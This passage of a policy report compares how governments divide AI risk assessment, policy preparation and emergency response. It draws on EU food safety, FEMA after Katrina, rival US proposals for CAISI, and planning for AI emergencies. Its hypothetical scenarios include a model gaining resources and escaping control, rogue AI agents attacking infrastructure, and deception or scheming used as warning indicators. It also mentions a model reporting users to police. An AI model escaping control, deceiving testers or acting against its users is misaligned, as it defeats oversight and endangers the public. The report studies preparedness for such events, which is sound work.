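Later experience suggests that too much distance between assessors and decision-makers can be a problem even inside one agency. In 2009 another National Research Council report, *Science and Decisions*, kept the conceptual distinction between assessing and managing risks but called for involving decision-makers from the start, so that assessors would answer the questions the decision depended on.

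### The European Food Safety Authority

Europe went further than the 1983 committee would have advised. In March 1996 the British government announced that BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, had probably caused a new fatal disease in people. The European Commission managed the common market in beef and took its scientific advice from committees attached to its own departments. In 1997 a European Parliament inquiry accused the Commission of putting the market ahead of public health, and criticised the strong British influence on the veterinary committee that had advised it.

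The Commission first tried separation internally, moving the scientific committees to its consumer-affairs department in 1997. In 2000 it proposed a fuller reform in a white paper, which quickly led to legislation, according to the University of Reading's guide to food law. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and transferred the committees' work on food to it.

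The preamble gives other reasons besides independence, including that the old system of scientific support could no longer cope with demand and that Europe had no effective way to collect and analyse data on its food supply. A better-funded set of committees inside the Commission might have solved those two problems, but it would have done less for public confidence, which the preamble mentions repeatedly.

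The law defines risk management as a process "distinct from risk assessment", in which officials weigh policy alternatives. The Commission must take EFSA's scientific opinions into account, along with other legitimate factors, such as the economic, ethical and traditional ones listed in the preamble. It can therefore restrict a food additive for other reasons even if EFSA finds it harmless. If the available information points to a possible harm but the science remains uncertain, the Commission may take provisional measures before the assessment is complete and review them later.

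The preamble to the same law calls for a stronger link between risk assessors and risk managers, a concern similar to the 1983 committee's. The law requires EFSA to help the Commission interpret its opinions when asked. EFSA also looks for emerging risks, so it does not depend entirely on others to decide what it studies.

The Commission kept responsibility for emergencies. It runs a rapid alert network to which national governments must immediately report serious risks from food, and EFSA can add scientific information to an alert. If national measures cannot contain a serious risk, the Commission can suspend sales. It normally does so through a committee of national representatives. In an emergency it can act provisionally after consulting the countries concerned, but must have the measure confirmed, changed or withdrawn within 10 working days. For a crisis it cannot handle with these powers,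 the Commission sets up a crisis unit in which EFSA must take part.

| Function | Who does it in EU food safety | Link to the other functions |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | EFSA | Commission and Parliament can request opinions; EFSA also looks for emerging risks |
| Policy | Commission, with national governments | Must take EFSA's opinions into account but may also weigh other factors |
| Emergency response | Commission, with national governments | EFSA helps to write the general crisis plan and joins the crisis unit |

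The EU's food safety system is the clearest precedent for giving assessment its own institution and leaving policy and emergency response together. It was severely tested in 2011, when an *E. coli* outbreak centred on Germany killed about 50 people. Officials in Hamburg wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers, at great cost to Spanish growers. A task force led by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) later traced the likely source to fenugreek seeds from Egypt, and the Commission had the seeds withdrawn and banned imports. EFSA was evidently able to work at emergency speed once called in, even as a separate assessor. But local officials had already made the expensive mistake, and it is unclear from this case whether a combined European agency would have been quicker.

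EFSA's independence did not settle arguments about trust either. In 2015 it concluded that the weedkiller glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in people, months after the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified it as a probable carcinogen. Critics objected that EFSA relied on unpublished industry studies, and the EU responded in 2019 with rules that made such studies public. This suggests that access to the evidence can matter as much to an assessor's credibility as its formal independence.

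Legislators changed EFSA's governance at the same time. The 2002 preamble called for a management board with no seats reserved for particular nationalities. Under the EU regulation in force in January 2026, each member state nominates one member, and the board also has two members from the Commission, two from the Parliament and four from outside groups. Governments therefore nominate 27 of the 35 voting members, or 77%. The board appoints the scientists on EFSA's panels and can dismiss EFSA's director, although governments may not instruct the scientists in ways that conflict with their independence. A legally separate assessor can thus become more closely tied to governments over time.

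It is unclear how much safer the split made European food. The 2002 law also required businesses to trace their ingredients and withdraw unsafe products, and other laws restricted what farmers could feed to cattle. Any of these rules may have prevented more harm than the new authority did.

### FEMA and Hurricane Katrina

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), created in 1979, brought together scattered federal disaster programmes. It helped states to prepare for disasters, coordinated the federal response and paid for much of the recovery. In 2003 it lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security, which soon moved some of FEMA's preparedness grants to an office that dealt mainly with terrorism. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, objected that year that removing preparedness from FEMA would damage its relationships with the states.

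In July 2005 Homeland Security Secretary Michael Chertoff announced that a new Preparedness Directorate would take over FEMA's remaining preparedness work, leaving FEMA to concentrate on response and recovery. The split had some logic, since one directorate could prepare for both terrorism and natural disasters while FEMA dealt with the disaster at hand.

Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August and killed well over a thousand people. The federal response was slow and badly coordinated. The new directorate decided on in July did not start work until October, so if separation contributed to the failure, it did so through the earlier transfers and the loss of staff and influence that went with them.

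Official inquiries treated the split as a contributing factor, though not the main one. A House of Representatives committee reported in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that emergency managers had warned for years that FEMA's preparedness was eroding. Many blamed the separation of preparedness work from the agency, the departure of experienced staff and the poor readiness of its response teams. The White House review listed 17 critical challenges, including communications, logistics and evacuation. A Senate committee, in *Hurricane Katrina: A Nation Still Unprepared* (2006), found failures of leadership and preparation at every level of government.

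The Senate committee's recommendation put more weight on structure than its findings did. It wanted to abolish FEMA and replace it with a stronger authority, still inside the department, that would both prepare for disasters and respond to them. A 2004 planning exercise known as Hurricane Pam illustrates the case for combining these functions. Officials worked through a scenario in which a major hurricane flooded New Orleans, and they foresaw much of what later happened, but the resulting plans were unfinished when Katrina struck. People who will have to carry out a plan have a strong reason to finish it. Still, FEMA had paid for the exercise, and a shortage of money had delayed the follow-up work, so keeping the functions together would not have been enough.

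Congress kept FEMA, and the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, signed in October 2006, returned most of the Preparedness Directorate's work to it from 31 March 2007. The act did not transfer the offices for cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, whose later successor is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). An AI-assisted attack on a hospital network could therefore involve both FEMA and CISA, whose functions the act deliberately kept separate.

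The act also protected the new arrangement by barring the secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's functions, requiring the agency's head to have emergency management experience, and letting that person advise the president directly. These changes make the effect of the merger hard to isolate. FEMA's response to Hurricane Sandy in 2012 won more praise than its response to Katrina, but by then the agency also had an experienced head and wider authority to send help before a state asked for it. In 2017, a decade after preparedness returned to the agency, FEMA was short of trained staff and supplies in the Caribbean when Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico.

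The FEMA dispute was about whether to separate disaster preparation from disaster response. Both are part of emergency response as the term applies to AI, so the case gives a government some reason to have the same office write the AI emergency plan, run the drills and lead the response. It gives almost no reason to put the model testers in that office too, because the dispute did not concern assessment. The National Hurricane Center, which forecast Katrina's path accurately, belonged to a different department from FEMA throughout, and its warnings reached federal and state officials days before the storm did.

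## Two American proposals: three linked capacities or one national centre

In 2025 two Washington think tanks proposed different ways for the US government to organise this work. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Janet Egan, Spencer Michaels and Caleb Withers, published by CNAS in November, proposes spreading the three functions across several existing agencies and a new working group. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists memo from around mid-year, proposes one enlarged centre that would both test models and warn the President.

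Both plans build on the same small office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. CAISI is easy to confuse with CISA, the cybersecurity agency, which has a different role in the CNAS plan.

### Who would do what under the CNAS plan

CNAS calls its three capacities situational awareness, policy agility and incident response. They correspond closely to assessment, policy preparation and emergency response.

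CAISI would do most of the assessment, ideally before a model is released. CNAS argues that these tests also give warning of what other models are likely to be able to do, because cheaper, foreign and open-weight models usually catch up soon afterwards.

The tests depend on voluntary access from companies, and CNAS doubts that this will last, partly because openness can damage a developer's reputation. Anthropic drew criticism in 2025 for disclosing that its model Claude Opus 4 would sometimes try to report a user's serious misconduct to the police or journalists, although later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer against helping the government test for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because of the legal risk. CNAS therefore wants Congress to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and wants the White House Office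 of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to prepare a plan for compulsory testing in case the voluntary arrangement fails.

Policy preparation would go to a working group led jointly by OSTP and the National Security Council (NSC), the President's forum for security decisions. The group would report to Congress every quarter and write "policy playbooks" for particular AI risks, listing the legal powers available and the officials to inform as a risk grows. CNAS wants these playbooks kept separate from those agencies follow during an incident. A policy playbook might cover which law could restrict a model that helps design pathogens, while an incident playbook covers how an agency isolates an infected network.

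CNAS models the working group on the Cyber Response Group, which the Obama administration established in 2016. That group meets regularly between crises and can set up a second group to run operations, as happened after the 2020 SolarWinds breach. CNAS wants a similar group for AI because a federal rule typically takes two or three years to complete.

Several of the existing emergency powers that CNAS lists fit an AI emergency badly. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act was the main law behind 65 of the 71 national emergencies that presidents have declared since 1976, but it covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. An American company's model that escaped from an American data centre might not qualify. CISA can issue directives that require compliance within hours, but they bind only federal civilian agencies and the contractors that run systems for them,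 so CISA could not use one to make a developer shut down a model. The main powers in the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence, had expired when CNAS published its report. A group that found these gaps before an emergency could ask Congress to fill them, so that officials would not have to improvise during one.

CNAS leaves emergency response mostly to existing agencies. CISA would update its incident playbooks with help from CAISI and the AI companies, and would run more exercises like the two it held on AI in 2024. Those exercises shaped its guidance on sharing information about AI incidents. The playbooks would need to define AI incidents to include attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and failures that spread to critical infrastructure. CNAS does not say who would command the response to something other than a cyberattack, such as an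 AI-assisted biological attack.

The plan does include one new response body, an AI Security Review Board that would investigate incidents afterwards. An earlier board for cyber incidents completed only three major investigations between 2021 and early 2025, when the Trump administration dismissed its members. Those members worked part-time, and the board had no power to demand evidence. CNAS would give the AI board full-time members and subpoena power, and would offer companies some protection from liability in return for cooperating.

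### Whether CAISI's lead role weakens the division

CNAS describes the three capacities as interconnected, because test results show where policy is out of date and incidents show what the tests missed. This does little to weaken the case for dividing the work among separate bodies, since they can share information, but there is a danger that they may not. CNAS cites the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which concluded that the government had the intelligence it needed to anticipate the attacks, but that it was scattered across agencies.

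A second recommendation fits less well with a division of labour. CNAS would make CAISI the government's "interagency lead for AI risks", and at one point describes the role as leading on AI risk management. But CNAS gives risk management, in the National Research Council's sense, to the working group. If CAISI could settle disputes between agencies over how to respond to a dangerous model, the testers would be making policy. The government would also have two leads, CAISI and the working group, and CNAS does not say which would prevail.

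However, the duties CNAS lists for the role are mostly technical. CAISI would evaluate models, advise other agencies and circulate findings, while those agencies kept their own specialists. Of its 100 proposed employees, 55 would be evaluation scientists or specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and 10 would be liaison staff. The proposal lists no policy staff. An office like that could hardly run federal AI policy, so "lead" probably means that other agencies would go to CAISI for technical answers. Saying so in the designation would remove most of the problem.

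CAISI's other conflicts of interest are a bigger concern. CNAS says the centre's success depends on good relations with developers while testing is voluntary. This dependence gives the testers a reason to soften unwelcome findings. CAISI would also help OSTP plan the compulsory regime, and so would advise on its own future powers. OSTP's control of the plan limits the second conflict but not the first.

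CNAS also cites aviation history that could support a more unified arrangement. Before 1958, several US agencies and the military shared responsibility for air safety, which led to bureaucratic conflict and weak enforcement. Congress then created the Federal Aviation Administration, and safety and public confidence improved. CNAS uses the case to argue that good regulation helps an industry grow, but the case also suggests that dividing responsibility among many agencies can weaken each of them.

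### The enlarged centre, CAISI+

In the Federation of American Scientists' memo, a fellow in its AI policy programme proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+". The expanded centre would stay in the Commerce Department and have separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research on making advanced AI reliable and controllable.

The boldest part concerns the centre's director. A statute would make the director the Principal Advisor on AI Risks to the President and the NSC, with authority to:

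- submit assessments to the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, when a risk is imminent or critical;
- call emergency meetings of the NSC's committees of cabinet members or their deputies;
- contact the National Security Advisor directly;
- issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" through the NSC's emergency channels.

The Federation of American Scientists gives three main reasons for the expansion. First, CAISI's budget was about a tenth of its British counterpart's, too little to evaluate the most advanced threats independently. Second, companies' own reports and occasional consultations with industry could not replace independent advice in an emergency. Third, some of what the centre would need, especially secure computing, takes so long to build that the government should start before the danger is clear. The memo allows at least 18 months for the centre to reach full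 capacity, with a target of early 2027.

CAISI+ would have no authority to order a developer to do anything. In an emergency, it would assess the threat and raise the alarm, leaving other agencies to act. OSTP and the White House budget office would study whether the government needed new powers, such as compulsory incident reports or access to models, and report the gaps to Congress. The White House would therefore do much of the policy preparation under both plans.

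The separate directorates might not protect the testing schedule from emergencies. Under the memo's staffing estimate, 40–60% of staff would do technical research, which includes evaluations, and 25–35% would work on security operations, such as attacking models to find their weaknesses. The rest would work on policy, strategy and support. No category is specifically for emergencies, so the emergency directorate would presumably borrow the evaluators, as in the shared team described earlier.

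The plan's secure computing is more distinctive. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numerical parameters of the trained model, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Other tests would use nuclear weapons data. The memo therefore calls for a facility that has no connection to outside networks and could withstand attacks by hostile states. It could be fairly small, with one estimate putting the need at 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train its Llama 3.1 model. Less sensitive tests could run on Energy Department computers.

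According to a summary of the memo by IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, CAISI should also not have to release companies' sensitive information under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies might then share more, but journalists and researchers would find it harder to check the centre's work.

### What the plans would cost

CNAS would give CAISI $59.2 million a year. The appendix to its proposal allocates $34.2 million for 100 employees ($342,000 each, including overheads), $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. It allocates nothing for the working group, the exercises or the review board, so the budget covers little beyond assessment.

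CAISI+ would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. Over five years at full budget, it would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion in total, compared with $296 million for CNAS's version of CAISI. At the bottom of that range, set-up accounts for $155 million of the $194 million difference. CNAS's budget has no line for a secure facility. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the centre could not safely hold a model's weights without one, which would severely limit its tests.

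Another think tank, IFP, later estimated that the tasks the Trump administration had given CAISI would cost $84 million a year, or $26 million for a version that ran only basic evaluations and set baseline standards. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported in July 2026 that CAISI had received only $10 million from Congress for the fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two. At CNAS's rate of $342,000 per employee, that would pay for 29 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or contracts. With so few staff, having people to run the tests matters more than which of the two designs is chosen.

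### A third view of CAISI's job

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, recommends $50–100 million a year for CAISI. It proposes splitting horizon-scanning, or foreseeing where AI is heading, between CAISI and the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats. One benefit is that the State Department could catch something CAISI missed. CAISI would act as a "frontier analysis unit" that receives confidential forecasts from companies and sends senior officials a quarterly report. It would also do the national security testing, as a "technical strike team" that lends its expertise to other agencies.

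The America First Policy Institute would also have CAISI act as industry's "front door" to government, including for companies that want less regulation, and support a programme to promote exports of American AI. CAISI could then be helping to sell a model abroad while testing whether it was dangerous. Congress broke up a similar mixture of duties at the Atomic Energy Commission.

At a House hearing early in 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described a narrower role for the centre, focused on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. By July he was also telling lawmakers that testing models was important and needed more money.

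### One alarming result under both designs

Suppose CAISI tests a model that its developer plans to launch in three weeks. In 4 of 10 attempts, the model takes control of a simulated water-treatment plant, which no earlier model has done. Each proposal implies what would happen next, though neither sets it out exactly.

Under the CNAS plan, CAISI would send the result to the working group. Officials there would consult the relevant playbook, ask other agencies for advice and take the matter to the President or senior advisers. The President or advisers would instruct an agency with the necessary legal power. The process would involve three handovers between organisations, but the second would be short because the NSC jointly leads the group and also serves the President.

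At CAISI+, the evaluators would pass the result to the centre's own emergency directorate. The director could take it directly to the President, who would instruct the agency. That would make one handover inside the centre and two between organisations.

| | CNAS plan | CAISI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handovers between organisations before the President hears | 2 | 1 |
| Handovers between organisations before an agency can act | 3 | 2 |
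| Who outside the centre can question the result before the President hears | The working group and the agencies it consults | Nobody, unless the director calls an NSC committee first |
| Later review | Review board, if an incident occurs | Government Accountability Office after three years, plus a National Academies study |

The time saved is probably modest. As an example with invented probabilities, if each handover between organisations had an independent 90% chance of happening on time, the whole chain would succeed 73% of the time under the CNAS plan. It would succeed 81% of the time with CAISI+ if the handover inside the centre always happened on time, but only 77% if that handover had a 95% chance. Moving a handover inside one organisation therefore helps only if it becomes more reliable there. The working group could lose far more time by waiting for its next meeting.

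CAISI+ would better preserve the caveats, because its director could bring the evaluators to the meeting with the President. One such caveat is that, with 4 successes in 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 12% to 74%.

The CNAS plan protects better against false alarms. Suppose the engineers who built the simulation had left in a default password that real plants always change. An official who knew water systems might notice this when the working group consulted other agencies, provided that CAISI had sent its method with the score. At CAISI+, the mistake could reach the President before any such check. A false alarm might delay a harmless product, and it would make the next warning less credible. The two outside reviews might find that the centre was generally careless, but they would come too late to correct this result.

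The director of CAISI+ could get much of the same protection by calling a committee of deputies before alerting the President. This would delay the alert by perhaps a day, and with three weeks until the launch, there would be time. But the memo lets the director choose, and a director who feared blame for a late warning might alert the President directly. In 2026 the same organisation argued that outside assessors should judge whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the CAISI+ plan includes no such check before a warning goes out.

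The opposite mistake is to ignore a sound result, which a direct line to the President could help prevent. The working group's leaders might withhold a finding because it threatened a product launch that the administration favoured. So might the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The director of CAISI+ could then take the finding straight to the President.

Events in 2026 suggest this worry is realistic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department blocked them with export controls. The results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among people close to the President. No one in the government had a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A Principal Advisor with a statutory right to call meetings would have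 been harder to leave out. But the President could still ignore or dismiss the Advisor, and the memo proposes no fixed term. In April the White House removed a new head of CAISI after four days.

Neither plan does enough to get a dangerous result to the people who protect water plants. IFP reports that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. The Federation of American Scientists mentions coordination with the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, and CNAS recommends stronger connections between agencies. Neither sets a deadline for passing on such a result.

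Under either design, the government could fix this by requiring CAISI to send the full result to CISA, the NSC and OSTP on the same day. It could also ask a second team, perhaps at an Energy Department laboratory, to repeat the test within a week. The department has worked with Anthropic since early 2024 to assess its models for nuclear risks, so this would not be entirely new. CISA could start warning utilities at once, while the government could wait for the second result before ordering a delay to the launch.

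## A proposal for an AI emergency preparedness unit

Both 2025 plans give testing priority over emergency response. CNAS would leave most of the response to existing agencies, and the Federation of American Scientists would assign it to one directorate of a testing centre. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a federal unit devoted entirely to AI emergencies. Their paper is the fullest early case for giving emergency response its own institution.

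Wasil and colleagues use a five-step method. They name a threat to national security, describe a plausible way it could unfold, list how the government could detect it, list what the government could do to prevent it or respond, and then look for gaps. The scenarios rest on assumptions that researchers dispute, such as that AI systems able to do AI research could sharply speed up progress. Wasil and colleagues claim only that these assumptions are plausible enough to plan for.

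Scenarios are good for finding gaps in preparedness, but they cannot rank them. A scenario can show that an official would not know whom to call in an emergency, but not how likely that emergency is, so it gives a government little help in choosing between AI drills and flood defences. Whoever writes the scenario may also pick one that exposes gaps they already suspected.

### Three scenarios

In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to automate much of its research, which speeds up about tenfold. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear a less careful rival would overtake them. Over days or months, the staff stop understanding the experiments, and the model gains enough resources and influence to escape control. Wasil and colleagues want the government to step in before that point and, in the first 48 hours after a warning,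 halt work on the model, secure its weights, and bring AI experts and national security officials together.

In the biological scenario, a company publishes a model's weights because its tests suggest that the safeguards will hold, though some of its scientists have doubts. Within a few months, someone finds an inexpensive way around the safeguards, and the model makes it much easier to develop biological weapons. The remaining scenario, in which a foreign state steals a model's weights, follows in more detail.

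Wasil and colleagues give a response plan only for the loss-of-control scenario. For the other two, they concentrate on prevention, since nobody can recall weights that others have already copied. This is sensible, but much of the prevention is policy work, because security rules for developers and limits on publishing weights need legal authority and months of drafting. An emergency unit could point out the need for such rules but would probably depend on another body to write them.

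### What the unit would do

The unit would forecast capabilities that matter for security, stay in regular contact with developers, write emergency plans and coordinate the departments involved. In an emergency, it would alert the President and the national security advisers. Its staff would include specialists in risk management, emergency preparedness and defence as well as AI. Wasil and colleagues do not propose a budget or headcount.

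The proposal also includes several measures for detecting dangers early. Officials would interview researchers at the three to five leading developers, perhaps monthly, about the most worrying capabilities they had seen and how far AI was speeding up their companies' own work. Researchers often notice such things before formal tests reveal them. In 2024 a presidential order required developers to report safety test results, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer required developers to report test results either.

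The government would also place inspectors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. They would attend meetings and see security-related information that an occasional visitor would miss. But each inspector would be one fewer expert for the testing centre, and inspectors who spent years at the same company might come to share its view of the risks.

Worried employees in the loss-of-control scenario do not know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues therefore want at least one government hotline with staff who can recognise an AI emergency. The government could add these staff to an existing line, such as CISA's or the FBI's, or set up a new one.

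Recognising an emergency may be hard because real ones should be rare. Suppose a hotline receives 500 reports a year, of which 2 concern a real emergency. If staff pass on 90% of the real ones and mistakenly pass on 5% of the others, they will pass on about 27 reports a year, of which only 7% will be real. A national security adviser who receives so many false alarms may start to ignore the reports.

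A second check would reduce false alarms. If evaluators reviewed the escalated reports and let through 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, about four reports a year would reach the adviser, and about 40% of those would be real. But the check would take time, and the government would miss a real emergency about every two and a half years instead of every five. These figures are invented, but any hotline faces the same trade-off.

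Wasil and colleagues want written response plans with triggers for activating them. Each plan would include a simple flowchart, the most important actions, and contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials. They cite the Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook*, a guide for first responders to accidents involving hazardous materials. Regular drills would test the plan and give staff practice in using it. Agencies would agree in advance on who does what, as FEMA and the nuclear regulator have done for radiological emergencies.

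Much of this could fit within an existing emergency system. Wasil and colleagues found no AI risks in FEMA's 2023 *National Preparedness Report* and suggest adding them to the wider preparedness system as a first step. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) makes a similar case for China, whose general emergency framework dates from the early 2000s. Using an existing framework is quicker than building one, but officials used to floods and fires may not know how to respond to a model that copies itself.

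Wasil and colleagues also argue that a government can invest in preparedness without affecting innovation. This is plausible for hotlines and drills, which require little from developers, but much less so for resident inspectors. A ban on publishing some models' weights would affect innovation directly.

### The stolen weights, from first signal to decision

In the theft scenario, a US developer has built a model as capable as the one in the loss-of-control scenario. This developer is more cautious and plans to pause further work for at least a few months while it looks for better safeguards. Its security is good by commercial standards but not good enough to keep out a determined state.

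In the scenario, the first warning comes when US intelligence agencies pick up signs that a foreign government knows about the model and may try to steal it. The agencies may not realise how much the model matters, and the developer's staff, who know what it can do, don't know who is after it. The two groups have met at workshops and roundtables but have no close working relationship. The government could have learned about the model through interviews or a resident inspector before the threat appeared.

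An analyst then has to pass the warning upwards, and may not know which office deals with AI. A senior official who receives it may fail to see the danger, because skill at AI research looks less like a weapon than knowledge of pathogens does. Wasil and colleagues call these problems gaps in escalation. Their unit would give the analyst an obvious place to send the warning, and briefings beforehand would help the official understand it.

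The government could then have the data centre locked down, help the developer improve its security, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected state, or disrupt that state's hacking operations before they begin. Different agencies would handle these actions, and Wasil and colleagues think each agency's responsibilities need to be much clearer. Bills in Congress in 2026 addressed the separate legal question of whether officials could force a lockdown on an unwilling company.

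The strength of evidence needed depends on the action. Suppose a lockdown costs $20 million, a theft would do $10 billion of harm, and the lockdown would halve the chance of a theft. The lockdown is then worth its cost if the chance of a theft is above 0.4%, because 0.4% × ½ × $10 billion = $20 million, so a fairly weak signal would be enough to justify it. Disrupting another state's networks could provoke retaliation, so it should require much stronger evidence. If a plan had one trigger for the whole emergency, officials would have to either lock down too late or disrupt networks too early.

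If they wait for proof, an insider helps the foreign state copy the weights. That state then uses the model to build more powerful ones without adequate safeguards, and may lose control of them. The United States has few options besides negotiating with whoever holds the weights. The scenario is a strong argument for deciding in advance who can order a lockdown and on what evidence, but a weaker one for creating a new unit, since the National Security Council could make those decisions ahead of time if it had the staff.

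### Who should do the forecasting

The unit's duty to forecast capabilities overlaps with assessment, because a testing centre that measures what models can do is also well placed to judge what the next ones will do. The proposal does not settle who would be in charge. It suggests that the AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) or CISA could interview developers, but it calls for the unit to have regular contact with them too, so a developer could have to answer the same questions from two or three agencies.

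There is a case for letting the unit make its own forecasts. Testers mostly study existing models, and a heavy testing schedule could leave them little time to forecast. A second group of forecasters might also notice something the first missed. But the unit would need many of the same scarce experts as the testers, and officials with two forecasts could choose the more convenient one. The unit would also have an incentive to make alarming forecasts, because its budget and influence would probably grow with the perceived danger.

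It would be better for the testing centre to make the forecast and for the emergency unit to work out what the forecast means for its plans. Suppose the centre estimates a 50% chance that a dangerous capability will arrive within 18 months and a 10% chance that it will arrive within six. If a plan takes six months to write and drill, starting today leaves a 10% risk that the capability arrives before the plan is ready. Starting in a year raises that risk to 50%. The planners therefore need to know the chance of an early arrival as well as the most likely date, and the centre would have to publish both.

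The unit would still need some technical staff of its own, if only to ask the centre good questions, but not enough to run tests.

### The pandemic office as a model

Wasil and colleagues take the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy as a model because it prepares for threats whose nature and timing nobody knows. Congress created the office in 2022, after COVID-19 exposed weaknesses in federal planning. It opened in July 2023 and took over the work of the White House's COVID-19 and mpox teams (AABB, 2023).

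The U.S. Code's section *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the office's director the President's principal adviser on the subject. The director's primary function is to give advice and support coordination across the government, so the office could rely on health agencies for most of the science. This is a reason to give an AI unit a similar coordinating role, but not a large forecasting staff.

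The office had 15 employees at its peak in 2024 and was empty from mid-2025, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. The Biden administration's staff had left, and Gerald Parker, whom Trump had appointed to lead it, had resigned. (Think Global Health counts the office as having had no director since Trump's second inauguration.) In July 2026 the administration appointed one official to run it, Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department. Trump had disbanded a similar White House unit in 2018 and, according to KVIA, a Texas television station, drew heavy criticism for it when COVID-19 arrived.

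The White House told NOTUS that three of its councils were handling the work together. Former officials replied that one person could not do the job of an office. Some of them had worked in that office and might be inclined to defend it, and nobody can show that a full staff would have handled the outbreaks of 2025 and 2026 better. The effect of short staffing on slower work is easier to see. A 2025 order gave the White House science office at most 180 days to issue new guidelines on research that can make pathogens more dangerous. The guidelines were still unfinished more than a year later, and a former official blamed staff turnover.

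The statute kept the office in existence even when nobody worked there, so the President could appoint someone in 2026 without asking Congress for a new law. An AI unit in the White House could lose its staff in the same way, because being close to the President would give it influence but also let a new President remove its staff. Moving it to a department would give it more career staff but put it further from the decisions.

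When the office's staff left, its playbook for outbreaks went to the National Security Council, although it is unclear how much officials have used it. An AI unit could give each agency a copy of its plans and have the agencies run the drills, so that some people who knew the plans would remain if the unit closed.

### Later planning for loss of control

Ten months after the 2024 proposal, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed a suitable US emergency plan among its open research questions. Researchers have since worked mostly on loss of control, where triggers for an emergency response are especially hard to define. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger one.

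Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by "loss of control". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reviewed 130 works on the subject and found that some definitions include failures that happen in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. A trigger might go off every week under a broad definition and too late under a narrow one.

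In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposed seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, so that organisations could agree on responses before a model crossed a critical threshold. The indicators would work better as grounds for investigation than for shutdown, because a model can deceive a tester without being able to escape.

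RAND has also shown what a drill might look like. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times, beginning in spring 2025, with participants playing the President's senior security advisers. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

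The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly do all of this at once, so officials using a flowchart that began with identifying who was responsible could be stuck for a week.

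The participants found some steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. A plan could begin with these. The participants doubted that the government could shut down selected systems quickly, and wanted plans prepared in advance for doing so, for contacting other governments and for talking to the public. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need the companies' help to analyse the attack.

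The results are only suggestive, because current or former officials filled just 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in a single session, and RAND's researchers wrote the scenario with loss of control in mind. Still, the participants found that they lacked a detailed response plan, which Wasil and colleagues had asked for a year earlier.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests automating some responses and leaving others to officials. If control is lost by accident, for example because many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers should stop them, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, officials should authorise increasingly severe measures and keep them in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Automatic breakers could save time in an accident,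 but the RAND exercise suggests that officials may not know at first which kind of event they face, so the breakers would have to be safe to use in both.

Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. Planning for an AI emergency would then include preparing food and medicine supplies for a long network outage. This work requires no knowledge of AI, so an emergency unit could start it without taking evaluators from the testing centre.

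Few governments appear to have made much progress on any of this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. It judged that 16 had relatively stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only about 40% had them for responding to incidents and recovering afterwards, and seven had them for warning other countries and holding joint exercises. The review could not cover secret plans, but a plan that foreign governments have never seen is of limited use when a model is spreading across borders.

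## The United States executive branch in 2026

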